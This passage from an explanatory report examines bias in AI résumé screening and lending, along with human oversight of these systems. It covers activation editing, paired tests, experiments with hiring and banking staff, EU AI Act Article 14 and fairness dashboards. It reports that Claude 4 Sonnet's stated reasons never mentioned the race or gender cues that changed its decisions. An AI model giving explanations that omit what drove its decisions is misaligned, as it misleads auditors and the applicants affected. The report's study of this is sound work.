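Researchers who have access to a model's internal calculations can look for bias there. A language model processes text in layers, and in each layer it represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Karvonen and Marks used these lists to find a direction that corresponds to race and another that corresponds to gender. For race, they proceeded as follows in each layer:

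1. They ran the model on short invented scenarios about White and Black people and averaged the activations for each group.
2. They subtracted one average from the other and rescaled the result. This gave a direction, u, along which the two groups differed.
3. They calculated where each group's average lay along this direction and took the midpoint, b.
4. While the model screened résumés, they moved every activation to that midpoint.

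The last step uses this formula:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Here v is the original activation, v′ is the edited one, and ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along the direction. In an invented example, the two groups' averages lie at 4 and 2, so the midpoint is 3. If one candidate's name produces an activation at 4.5 and another's at 1.8, both move to 3. Everything else about the activations stays the same, so the model loses this signal of race but can still use the rest of the résumé.

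In the four open models, the edit usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 point and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when a résumé indicated race only through an affiliation with a historically Black college, although the researchers had found the direction using other kinds of text. The gaps shrank when the researchers removed the models' internal representation of race, which is strong evidence that this representation helped cause the biased decisions.

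The edit also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. In the realistic setting, it raised the share of candidates that Gemma-3 12B accepted from 53.5% to 67.0%. Closing the gaps probably doesn't explain all of that increase, so the edit may have made the model more lenient towards everyone. An employer who used this method would have to check whether the model still selected suitable people.

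Inspecting a model's internals can also reveal differences that do not show up in its decisions. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) found a direction for expertise in the activations of three small open models by comparing sentences typical of experts and novices. Pushing one model's activations towards expertise raised its hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 24.8%. Race and gender affected where candidates lay along directions like this one, yet hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups.

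This could be an early warning that the model would discriminate in other circumstances, but it does not show that the model has harmed anyone. The label "expertise" is also somewhat uncertain. In one of the three models, rejected candidates often scored higher on expertise than accepted ones, apparently because the model relied more on other qualities such as teamwork.

### Whether stated reasons can clear a system

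The three kinds of evidence require very different access to the system.

| | Stated reasons | Paired tests | Internal inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can detect | A bias that the model mentions | Whether a cue changes decisions, and by how much | Whether a model represents a trait, and whether editing this changes decisions |
| Who can run it | Anyone who receives the reasons | Anyone who can submit altered résumés | Specialists with access to the model's internals |
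| Can miss | Any influence that the model leaves out | Cues and job settings that nobody tests | Traits that nobody looks for, and effects on real applicants |

Auditors should not use a model's stated reasons to clear it of bias. In the 63 cases where race or gender had changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, the model never mentioned either, and an unbiased model would not have mentioned them. If biased and unbiased models write the same kinds of reasons, reading more reasons does not help an auditor tell the models apart.

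A reason that cites a protected characteristic is worth investigating, but someone still has to test whether that characteristic affected the decision. Grok's remarks about applicants' backgrounds could mean that those backgrounds affected its decisions, or only that its explanations included more of the information it had detected.

This limits how a company can use such reasons in court. Under the new American lending rule, a lender could offer them as evidence that it did not intend to discriminate, but they should carry little weight if nobody has checked them. Unchecked reasons are also a weak basis for refusal letters under Regulation B and explanations under the GDPR, which have to reflect the actual decision.

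Paired tests are the most practical alternative for an employer, provided they use its real instructions and cover the decisions it makes. Like Barach's flags, they can also help choose which cases a person should review. Todd Baker's rejection looked well reasoned and would hardly have stood out to someone reading the model's explanations, but running his résumé again under a different name would have flagged it at once.

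## Hiring and lending staff who were shown the AI's bias

A flag on Todd Baker's rejection would have helped him only if a recruiter had acted on it. The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals correct a system when they can see its bias. It asked 1,411 personnel and banking staff in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants. Some of the staff got advice from software that used gender and nationality, and they could see on screen how both affected each applicant's grade. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*.

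### Real applicants and real money

The applicants were 528 members of the public who had done two tasks in February 2023. In one, they had five minutes to solve as many small sums as they could, such as 2 + 4 + 3 + 7, and got 61 right on average. In the other, they imagined receiving a loan of 100 points that would grow to 300, and decided how much they would give back to the lender. They could keep everything, but on average they gave back 108 points.

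That summer, the professionals saw 12 pairs of these applicants and picked one from each pair. Personnel staff hired applicants to do the sums and earned four points per correct answer, minus a wage of 100 points. Banking staff earned whatever the borrower had decided to repay. Each professional was paid for one of their choices, at €4.30 per 100 points. Payments averaged €6.00 in hiring and €4.40 in lending.

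The staff knew six things about each applicant: gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score. (The "interview" was really a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence.)

For each task, the researchers trained two models to predict which applicants would be in the top 30%. The "generic" model used all six facts, while the "fair" one left out gender and nationality. The researchers had first tried keeping all six facts and adjusting the training data to remove the bias, but could not get satisfactory results for gender and nationality at the same time. Leaving both out lowered the models' accuracy from about 91% to 84.5%. Both generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

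Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 chose without any AI, 474 had the fair system and 477 had the generic one.

### The grades on the screen

Before choosing, staff stated which characteristics mattered to them and what type of applicant they preferred. Staff who had an AI then saw its preferences in the same format. Those with the generic system also read that its grades included the effect of gender and nationality, so relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Those with the fair system read that relying on it would ensure they did not discriminate.

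Every applicant came with an overall grade and a grade for each characteristic. The researchers produced the individual grades with LIME. A conference paper by the same team, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, gives this example of the generic system's advice:

| | Applicant A | Grade | Applicant B | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
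| Gender | Male | + + | Female | − − |
| Age | 18–34 | + | 35–54 | = |
| Nationality | German | + | Italian | − |
| Education | Middle | = | Low | = |
| Income | High | + + | High | + + |
| Interview | Low | − | Low | − |
| Overall | | + | | − |

A person with no knowledge of statistics can see from the table that applicant B loses marks for being a woman. Few employers would show their recruiters such a table, so this test gives explanations a better chance of helping people to intervene than they would usually have in practice.

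### Equal trust in the fair and the biased system

The researchers had predicted that staff would follow the fair system more often than the generic one, but they found no difference. The two groups also rated their systems equally fair, although staff with the generic system had read about its bias a few minutes earlier.

Staff did not follow either system very closely. Even when two applicants' overall grades were two levels apart, staff picked the better-graded one only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

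Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main problem was algorithm aversion and not automation bias. The staff's results suggest that they would have earned more by following the advice:

| | Staff without AI | Staff with fair AI | Staff with generic AI | Fair AI's own picks | Generic AI's own picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring: correct sums | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 | 64.8 |
| Lending: points repaid | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 | 114.9 | 119.8 |

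Staff without an AI chose no better than chance, and an AI did not improve their choices. However, the models' advantage may be exaggerated because they were trained on data from the same 528 people they later assessed.

The staff also had little money at stake. By not following the fair system, personnel staff lost an average of 1.3 correct sums per hire, worth about 22 cents, compared with about 84 cents for the generic system. In later interviews, participants complained that they had received no feedback on their own choices or the AI's, so they could not have learned which was better.

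The generic system's picks were the most profitable, so people earned more by following the biased advice. Real employers and lenders face the same incentive whenever a protected characteristic helps to predict something that affects their profits.

### The effect on women, men and Italians

Without an AI, both male and female staff chose women more often than men with the same age, education, income and interview score, even though 51% of all staff had said they preferred male applicants. Staff overall also favoured Germans, although Italian staff did not.

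The disadvantage for men disappeared with the fair system. According to the conference paper, the generic system reversed it, putting women at a disadvantage instead. The full report's summary agrees, although one passage in the report says only that the generic system reduced the disadvantage for men. The reversal was clearest among male staff.

The generic system also made staff less likely to choose Italians. This included Italian staff, who had not disadvantaged Italians when choosing alone. The fair system ignored nationality but did not help Italian applicants much. German staff who used it continued to favour Germans.

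So staff passed on some of the generic system's bias and added their own preferences to the fair system's advice. But they also weakened the generic system's bias considerably by ignoring most of its advice, both good and bad. Had the system decided alone, it would have picked the better-graded applicant every time. Choosing at random would have protected applicants from bias better than the staff did, with about equally good choices.

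Gaudeul and colleagues also tested whether even an unbiased system might help a prejudiced employer discriminate. An employer might hire a man unless a woman seems at least 2 points better. If her work would be worth 7 points and his 6, an accurate system reports those scores and the man gets the job. Without the system, the employer has to guess, and might put the woman at 8 and the man at 5 and hire her. Better information would remove the errors that sometimes lead the employer to hire her.

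The experiment did not support this. Staff who expressed a stronger preference for women or Italians chose them more often, but the effect of these preferences was about the same whether staff used the fair system, the generic system or no system.

### What staff wanted to know before overriding

The researchers interviewed 13 of the participants and discussed the results with some of them in small groups. Participants distinguished between their own biases, their organisation's and society's, but they saw their job as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. If a bank's system marks women down, a loan officer who thinks this way may see the bias and still regard it as company policy.

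They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. In the experiment, they had learned that the generic system might lead them to discriminate, but not what to do about it. They could have ignored the grade for gender and worked out a new overall grade, rejected the advice only in close cases, or stopped using the system. Each would have led to different decisions, and the screen did not make any of them easy.

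Participants thought people were better than software at judging an applicant's particular situation and "soft" qualities, such as how someone comes across in an interview. That may be true, but they couldn't show it in the experiment because they saw the same six facts as the generic system.

### What the experiment cannot separate

The experiment was unusually realistic in some ways, with professional decision makers, real applicants, and models that had been trained on data. But every group that had an AI also had explanations, so nobody knows how much difference the explanations made. That depends on how often staff would have followed the generic system if they had seen only the overall grades. At 70% of the time, the explanations would have prevented a lot of discrimination, while at 55% they would have achieved nothing.

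The explanations also came with the warning and the summary of the AI's preferences. A follow-up experiment could show one group of staff only the overall grades, a second group the detailed grades as well, and a third group both kinds of grades and the warning. Staff could also earn more than a few cents for better choices.

The "fair" system may also have been biased, because removing gender and nationality does not remove their proxies. For example, women earn less than men on average, so a model that favours applicants with high incomes will tend to favour men. The comparison is therefore between a generic system that used gender and nationality directly and a "fair" one that may have used them indirectly.

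The analysis would largely miss such an effect because it compared men and women with the same income and other characteristics, as the New York regulator's Apple Card analysis did. Any advantage that men gained from higher incomes would not count as a gender gap.

### People who did not know about the bias

In a study from the United States, people followed the AI much more closely. For *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 online participants, most of them not professional recruiters, choose job applicants with the help of simulated AI recommendations. To hide the study's purpose, the researchers told participants only that it was about whether the AI's recommendations were similar to people's and made decisions more efficient.

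Each participant saw five résumés for one of 16 jobs, ranging from housekeeper to nurse practitioner, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were men with similar qualifications. Two were white, and the other two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. Their names and their membership of student or cultural organisations indicated their race. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose him.

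The first round had no AI. In each of the next three, an AI recommended some candidates without giving reasons. In random order, it was neutral in one round, moderately biased in one and severely biased in one. To set the moderate bias, the researchers measured how strongly three real language models preferred white candidates. They also tested the reverse preference. The severely biased AI recommended everyone from one group and nobody from the other.

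Participants had to choose three people, so they always chose more from one group than from the other. The table compares how often most of the people they chose were white with how often the AI favoured white candidates.

| AI's recommendations | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: participants | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
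| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Always favour white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Always favour the other group | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Participants copied the AI's bias almost exactly when it was moderate and resisted it only a little when it was severe. The AI's output largely determined their decisions, whereas the Commission's staff mostly decided for themselves.

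The figures of 90% and 55% measure different things, though, so comparing them exaggerates the contrast. Wilson's participants chose three of the four qualified candidates, so even the less favoured group always got at least one place. If they favoured white candidates 90% of the time, 95% of white candidates and 55% of the others got an interview, which is an impact ratio of 0.58. If the Commission's staff had chosen between two groups, one always graded two levels higher than the other, the selection rates would have been 55% and 45%. The ratio would then have been 0.82, just above the usual warning threshold.

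Knowing about the bias cannot fully explain why the Commission's staff were more independent than Wilson's participants, because the staff were equally reluctant to follow the fair system. Wilson's participants also had little time, and the qualified candidates were about equally good, so a recommendation was a convenient way to choose between them. The Commission's applicants differed in several ways, and the staff had just stated their own preferences, which may have encouraged them to stick to those.

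Other evidence suggests that noticing a bias can help people resist it. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people relied less on an AI's recommendations when they noticed the bias. In their own study, some participants said the recommendations were not important to them. When the severe bias matched common stereotypes, with white candidates recommended for high-status jobs and others for low-status ones, it changed these participants' choices by only 4 percentage points on average, compared with 49 points when it went against the stereotypes. They may have noticed the bias only when it was familiar.

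This result is exploratory and needs confirmation. If it holds, people may be poor at catching the kind of bias found in many newer language models, which favours Black and female candidates, contrary to the usual expectations.

Wilson and colleagues also had some participants first take an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Employers sometimes use such tests in training on unconscious bias. Participants who took the test first seemed to choose about 13% more candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

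The results matter because human review is common. Wilson mentions a survey in which 80% of organisations that used AI in hiring said they did not reject applicants without human review (University of Washington, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*, 2025). If their reviewers behave like Wilson's participants, many of these reviews change very little.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

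European law will soon depend heavily on such reviewers. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination. The people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output and decide not to use it. Gaudeul and colleagues point out that Article 14 does not require providers to use explanation methods such as LIME.

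The EU has postponed Article 14 for credit and hiring systems until 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Before then, an employer can use such a system without meeting the article's requirements, although data protection and discrimination law still apply.

The article names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that it is the only psychological bias the Act names, and that they know of no earlier EU law that explicitly names one.

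They see a mismatch between who must make overseers aware of automation bias and who can do something about it. The Act places this duty only on the provider, which controls the system's design, screen and instructions. The Act requires the bank or employer that uses the system to choose competent overseers. But the bank or employer also decides how many files a reviewer must get through in a day, how much training she gets and whether anyone holds her accountable for the result, all of which can affect how much she relies on the system.

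Laux and Ruschemeier also fear that providers will simply add a notice about automation bias to their products. They argue that Article 14 should require measures that make over-reliance less likely. The Commission's experiment supports them. Its notice was about discrimination, not over-reliance, but it was much more specific than a general reminder to be careful. Staff still followed the generic system as often as the fair one.

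The experiment also suggests that the Act's focus is too narrow. The Commission's staff trusted both systems too little to benefit from their predictions, and some used their freedom to favour their own nationality. A warning about automation bias could make this worse by encouraging people to override good advice. Laux and Ruschemeier think lawmakers may have accepted this risk because they preferred human errors to letting machines take over decisions. Applicants who are passed over because of their nationality may not share that preference.

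It will also be hard to prove that a reviewer relied too much on a system. A single approval is almost no evidence of this, because the system may have been right. Usually someone has to compare many decisions with what the reviewers would have decided without the system, as both experiments did.

The definition of effective human oversight used by the EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), would make such comparisons necessary. It requires oversight to have a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", for example by preventing harm or promoting fairness. A bank could not meet this standard just by showing that its staff had a button for rejecting the advice.

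### Can oversight excuse a bad system?

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, goes further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), arguing that requiring human oversight can make matters worse by creating a false sense of security that makes flawed systems look acceptable. Many policies let public bodies use risky algorithms as long as a person supervises them, but the research suggests that people are bad at supervising them. An agency can introduce a faulty system because someone is there to catch its mistakes, and when that person fails, the agency and the vendor can avoid responsibility.

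Green would therefore require a public agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision, and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works, before using it. The public could then review these reasons, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

A private bank has no comparable approval process, but the rest of the argument still applies. Suppose a vendor offers a lender something like the Commission's generic system. When the lender's lawyers worry about bias, the vendor assures them that a loan officer will always make the final decision. The experiments give the lawyers little reason to feel reassured. Wilson's team similarly writes in Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* that current rules calling for human involvement do not solve the problem.

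The best reply is that catching bias is only one reason to involve a person. In *Better together*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) give two others. A person can be held responsible, which software cannot, and a person can show empathy for someone's circumstances. Their example is a teacher who talks to a failing student and discovers a learning disability. Software given only the grades would have marked the student down. Despite their results, Wilson and colleagues also want to keep people involved for their flexibility, accountability and moral judgement.

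Empathy is the more convincing of the two reasons. Neither experiment tested it, because participants could not talk to the applicants or learn anything beyond the file. A loan officer who hears that a customer has just moved house or recovered from an illness can correct a decision even if she is bad at spotting bias in a list of grades.

Responsibility is a less convincing reply to Green. A loan officer handles one application at a time, so it is hardly fair to blame her for a pattern she cannot see. It makes more sense to hold the bank responsible, since it can count how many women it approves, and this is close to what Green proposes.

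The reply therefore justifies having a person who can listen to applicants and change decisions, but not using a biased system because such a person exists. The legal analysis *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that organisations should continuously test whether human control works, since untested oversight may fail to protect people or even leave them worse off.

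*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), the Commission's summary of its experiment, likewise recommends monitoring the results of AI-assisted decisions and giving staff data on their performance and possible biases. A bank could start by having some loan officers assess a sample of past applications with the software's advice and others assess the same applications without it. If the officers who saw the advice approved fewer women, the bank would know it could not rely on loan officers to correct the software.

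## Displays designed to show reviewers where a system is unfair

The Commission's staff could see when an applicant lost marks for being a woman, but their screens did not show how women did overall. As the home ownership example showed, accurate explanations of single decisions can hide a large gap between groups. An obvious remedy is to show the gap on the screen. This seems to work better for people who check a whole system than for people who decide one case at a time.

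### Four measures of the same system

Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, tested FairAware, a dashboard they built for people without technical training. It shows how fairly software suggests vacancies to job seekers. The software compares a candidate's skills with those a vacancy requires, and either suggests the vacancy or doesn't.

Suppose it suggests a vacancy to 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and the only reason for the difference is that the women have fewer skills on record (these numbers are invented). FairAware's four measures would describe the women's results like this:

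| Measure | What it compares | Result for women |
|---|---|---|
| Group balance | Women's rate with the average rate (45% − 52.5%) | −7.5 points |
| Impact ratio | Women's rate with men's rate (45 ÷ 60) | 0.75 |
| Consistency | Each woman with the candidates most like her: the average share who got the same result | 0.90 |
| What-if fairness | Each woman with a copy of her listed as a man: the share whose result changes | 0% |

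Group balance and the impact ratio point to a problem. Consistency and what-if fairness suggest there is little or no problem, because software that considers only skills treats people with similar skills alike and ignores whether a candidate is listed as a man. All four results are correct. Whether the women have a valid complaint depends on why they have fewer skills on record, which none of the measures can show.

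FairAware also converts the four results to a common scale and combines them into an overall fairness score, using weights the user chooses. If the results in the table convert to 60, 50, 90 and 100, equal weights give a score of 75. Putting 40% of the weight on each of the last two measures and 10% on each of the others gives 87. Reversing those weights gives 63. The software is the same each time, so users should know what the measures mean before they set the weights.

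### Finding the group without understanding the measure

Thirty-five personnel staff and 35 job seekers tried the dashboard, spending about 17 minutes on three tasks. They saw results for 10,000 invented candidates. The researchers had built known disadvantages into these candidates' records, such as two fewer skills on average for women and for people aged 54 or over. In one task, participants chose a characteristic, such as age, and named the group that faced the most bias.

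Of the 70 participants, 42 named the right group. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "female", and 14 were wrong. Personnel staff did no better than job seekers. Successful participants tended to be younger and to spend longer on the task, but neither their understanding of the dashboard nor their confidence predicted success. The researchers did not set the time, so it is unclear from this study whether extra time helps people find the bias or careful people simply take longer.

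Participants also took the same comprehension test before and after the tasks, and the median score rose from 39.6% to 43.2%. Most of the marks were for questions about the overall fairness score, so a low result does not necessarily mean that someone misunderstood the four measures.

However, many participants struggled with the impact ratio. When Verheyden and colleagues asked what a ratio of 0.75 means, 57% chose the right answer from a list before the tasks and 61% afterwards. Participants then had to explain the ratio in their own words, with the list still in view. Before the tasks, 16 of the 40 who had chosen correctly scored zero on this explanation. The measure is easy to get backwards, and even the paper's own discussion describes a high impact ratio as a sign of unfairness, when it is a low ratio that signals it.

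People can find the worst-off group without this knowledge because the dashboard puts the groups with the most bias on its main page and colours bad results. That is enough to raise an alarm, but not to decide whether a gap is acceptable or what to do about it. When a task asked what other characteristics might have influenced the bias, only ten participants used the page built for that purpose. Participants already familiar with fairness measures felt they understood the dashboard better, but they scored hardly any better on the test. The employee who feels most confident using the dashboard may therefore not be the best person to check for bias.

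The 42 out of 70 figure could also overstate how much the dashboard helped. The researchers planted biases that personnel staff had described in interviews, so a participant who chose gender could have guessed "women" without looking at the results. The study had no comparison group without the dashboard. An unexpected bias, such as one against men, would be a harder test, especially since Wilson's participants seemed to notice an AI's bias mainly when it matched a familiar stereotype.

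### Highlighted words and wrong recommendations

Deciding individual cases, as a recruiter or loan officer does, is harder than naming a group, because they must recognise which recommendations are wrong and override them. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) tested whether explanations help with this.

In one study, 600 members of the public read 14 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. An AI recommended an answer each time. Six of its recommendations were wrong, and all six fitted a stereotype. It recommended "teacher" for three female professors and "professor" for three male teachers.

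One group of participants saw only the recommendations. A second group also saw highlights on job-related words that had influenced the AI, such as "research". A third group saw highlights on words associated with gender, such as "husband". The researchers had trained two models on different vocabularies and chosen biographies on which the models agreed, so all three groups saw the same recommendations.

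Participants who saw the gendered words considered the AI less fair. They overrode it 4.5 percentage points more often than participants who saw job-related words, according to Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary. But their overrides were no more likely to be right. Participants were correct 59.5% of the time without highlights, 58.0% with gendered words and 56.9% with job-related words, and these differences could be due to chance.

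Participants' decisions became more equal. Without highlights, they mistook 41.3% of the female professors for teachers but only 21.9% of the male ones, a gap of 19.3 points after rounding. Highlighting gendered words cut the gap to 9.7 points, but participants did not get better at finding errors, and the gap shrank partly because they mistook more male professors for teachers.

The gap grew when the job-related words were highlighted. This is worrying because a company could make its reviewers more willing to accept stereotyped recommendations by highlighting innocent-looking words, without changing any of the recommendations.

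There does not seem to be a direct replication, but *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Written explanations increased how often people followed good advice or rejected bad advice by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations did not make people noticeably better at catching mistakes. People rejected bad advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them.

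### True figures about a biased lending model

Highlighted words give only indirect evidence of unfairness between groups. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when people learn the actual figures. They had 350 online participants judge whether loan applicants would repay on time, with a prediction for each applicant from a model the researchers had deliberately biased against women.

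For some participants, the model used the applicant's gender. For the others, it used the applicant's college and marked down graduates of women's colleges. Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each fact had raised or lowered the prediction.

After participants had judged ten applicants, the researchers told them that the model had predicted that 60% of the men but only 40% of the women would repay on time, which fails the four-fifths rule. Some participants in the college version also learned which colleges were mostly for women. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

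The figures had no significant effect on the decisions of people who had not seen the bar charts. Participants who saw the bar charts without the figures accepted fewer women, even when the chart included gender and they recognised that the model was unfair. Perhaps the charts gave them reasons to agree with the model.

Participants who had both the charts and the figures accepted more women than they had before learning the figures, but this increase may only have undone the harm from the charts. They were more likely to recognise the bias than people who had neither, but their decisions were not significantly fairer. One participant reasoned that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

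### The parole experiment

A more recent experiment seems much more encouraging. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans without special expertise to grant or deny parole. The cases came from COMPAS records, which show who was later arrested again. The researchers copied each criminal history across candidates of different sex and ethnicity, so that Black and white candidates, and men and women, had equally serious records and reoffended equally often.

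Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI's recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. The order of the three conditions varied.

The chart defines bias as a difference in how reliable the AI's advice to deny parole is. Suppose that 70% of the white candidates it would refuse go on to reoffend, compared with 55% of the Black candidates. The bias is then 15 points, and the AI is wrong more often when it recommends keeping a Black candidate in prison. Horizontal bars on the chart show how much each input contributes to this. A developer could calculate the contributions by shuffling one input among the candidates several times:

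contribution = bias − average bias after shuffling

If shuffling the number of earlier crimes reduced the bias to 5 points, that input would account for 10 of the 15.

Daish and colleagues describe this calculation but did not use it. They had no real model to examine, so they filled the charts with randomly generated figures. The AI's advice was also artificial. It recommended parole equally often for every group, and equally often for people who would and would not reoffend, so it was right exactly half the time.

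| | Alone | AI advice | AI advice and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy gap between men and women | 24.5 points | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Accuracy gap between Black and white candidates | 26.6 points | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap in parole refusals between men and women | 22.9 points | 18.8 | 11.7 |
| Gap in parole refusals between Black and white candidates | 27.1 points | 18.8 | 14.4 |
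| Overall accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 58.9% | 56.6% |

The gaps between groups shrank by about half or more, while accuracy and reliance on the AI hardly changed. Participants rated the version with the chart 65.2 out of 100 for usability, compared with 72.8 for the AI's advice alone.

Because the charts were random, nobody could have used them to identify the wrong recommendations. At face value, the experiment shows that a warning about bias makes people treat groups more equally, but not that people can use true information to detect a biased system.

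### Why the gaps may have shrunk by chance

The experiment may not even show that a warning works, because the number of decisions differed between conditions. In 8 decisions, a participant judges four men and four women, so one more mistake about the women than about the men produces a gap of 25 points. In 32 decisions, one extra mistake produces a gap of about 6 points. The researchers recorded the size of each participant's gap and ignored its direction, so chance gaps in favour of women could not cancel out those in favour of men.

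An unbiased person who is right 60% of the time would, by chance, have an average accuracy gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 20 over 16 and 14 over 32. The accuracy gaps in the experiment were slightly smaller than this in every condition, so the participants may have had little bias for the chart to reduce.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) explain in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that small samples exaggerate unfairness, because the variance an auditor measures between groups is, on average, the real variance plus the average sampling error. In an example with census data, differences between groups looked statistically significant until Lum and colleagues corrected for this.

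Daish and colleagues say they ran a simulation before the study and found that the different numbers of decisions did not matter. That finding is hard to reconcile with the calculation above. They could check it by comparing the same number of decisions from each condition.

The results for sex are also consistent with chance. The charts were only about ethnic bias, yet the gaps between men and women shrank about as much as those between Black and white candidates. The warning might have made participants more careful in general, but a larger number of decisions would also have shrunk the gaps.

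The average share of parole refusals that were correct rose from 45.3% when participants decided alone to 62.8% with the chart, but this increase may be less impressive than it looks. Half the candidates reoffended and participants were right 60% of the time overall, so more than half of all refusals taken together must have been correct. An average below half suggests that participants who refused very few people strongly influenced it, which is more likely when each person makes only 8 decisions.

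Small groups are also a problem for dashboards. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) warns that small samples distort common fairness measures, including those for disparate impact. FairAware sensibly displays "not enough data" instead of results for small groups.

### Who should see which display

A dashboard of group results is most useful to people who can change the system or stop using it, such as auditors or personnel managers choosing between vendors, because it displays the kind of pattern they are looking for. They need enough time to study it, and someone should check that they understand it. Verheyden and colleagues suggest building short quiz questions into the dashboard and holding several short sessions. In their view, a confident user who has skimmed the screen once does not provide the human oversight that the AI Act requires.

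Group results are much less useful to someone reviewing a single application. In the invented example, the software did not suggest the vacancy to 55 of the 100 women. Suppose the job would have suited ten of those 55. A reviewer who knows only that the impact ratio is 0.75 could raise it to 1 by picking 15 of the 55 at random. On average, they would find fewer than three of the ten suitable women and suggest the job to about twelve whom it would not suit. Even with a ratio of 1, most of the women wrongly passed over would still not hear about the job.

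This reviewer needs information about the case itself, such as a flag like Barach's, which could show that the applicant's group changed the decision. The reviewer also needs a rule for what to do next, which the Commission's staff asked for. Highlighted words are a poor substitute because they affect how much people trust the software without helping them find its mistakes.

An employer or bank that knows enough to warn its reviewers about a bias should first try to remove the bias from the system. Goyal and colleagues think warnings may still help when that is not possible, for example when a company uses a vendor's model that it cannot alter. Such a company could also switch vendors.

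## Which loan applications go to a person

Few lenders can afford to have a person study every application, so they must choose which ones staff see. The simplest way is to refer the applications that the software cannot decide, which German banks already do with a traffic-light system. Computer scientists have proposed a more precise version that measures how uncertain each prediction is. Explanations are another way to choose, because they can show that a high-confidence prediction was made for a bad reason.

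### The traffic light in German banks

In *Crediting Humans* (2025), Züger, Mahlow and colleagues studied how German banks decide on consumer loans of up to about €1 million. They held a round table with 13 experts and then interviewed 19 people, ten of whom worked for lenders. The others included debt counsellors, researchers and staff of SCHUFA and the financial regulator BaFin.

The bank's software combines data such as income, spending and repayment history with a credit agency's score and shows a coloured light. It follows fixed rules that reflect management's decisions and does not use machine learning.

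| Light | Recommendation | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Approve | Front-desk staff generally grant the loan |
| Yellow | None | A risk analyst reviews the application and decides |
| Red | Refuse | Front-desk staff generally refuse, unless they arrange an exception |

When the data are clear, front-desk staff have no authority to decide on an application, according to HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a summary by the research institute that led the study. The software is therefore the key decision maker for most green and red applications, while the analyst is for yellow ones. One credit risk expert insisted in an interview that people make all the decisions, since an analyst can approve a loan despite a poor rating or refuse one despite a good rating, but analysts can do this only for the applications that reach them.

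Exceptions arise when staff know something the software cannot record. One adviser described a couple in which the man had accepted severance pay shortly before retiring. The money would easily last until his pension started in ten months, but the software treated him as having no income. In another case, parents on parental leave wanted a mortgage. An employee thought their situation made sense and told a colleague to process the application by hand.

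In both cases the applicants had to tell someone about their situation. An online application form may have no free-text field for mentioning severance pay. If banks move more applications online and cut front-desk staff, some applicants who would now get an exception will probably be refused.

The same freedom can hurt applicants. An adviser who saw nothing wrong with a business customer might hear from the credit department that the bank had stopped lending to that industry after a default. A financial researcher had heard of a bank that refuses loans when an employee has a bad gut feeling, even if everything else looks good.

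It is unclear whether staff decide better than the software would have. The evidence consists of interviews, and people tend to remember the exceptions that worked out. Züger and colleagues recommend comparing different arrangements, including full automation. A bank could start by comparing default rates between loans that staff approved despite a red light and loans with a green light. Refusals would be much harder to check, because the bank can't see whether a refused customer would have repaid.

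### What limits the staff, and who checks them

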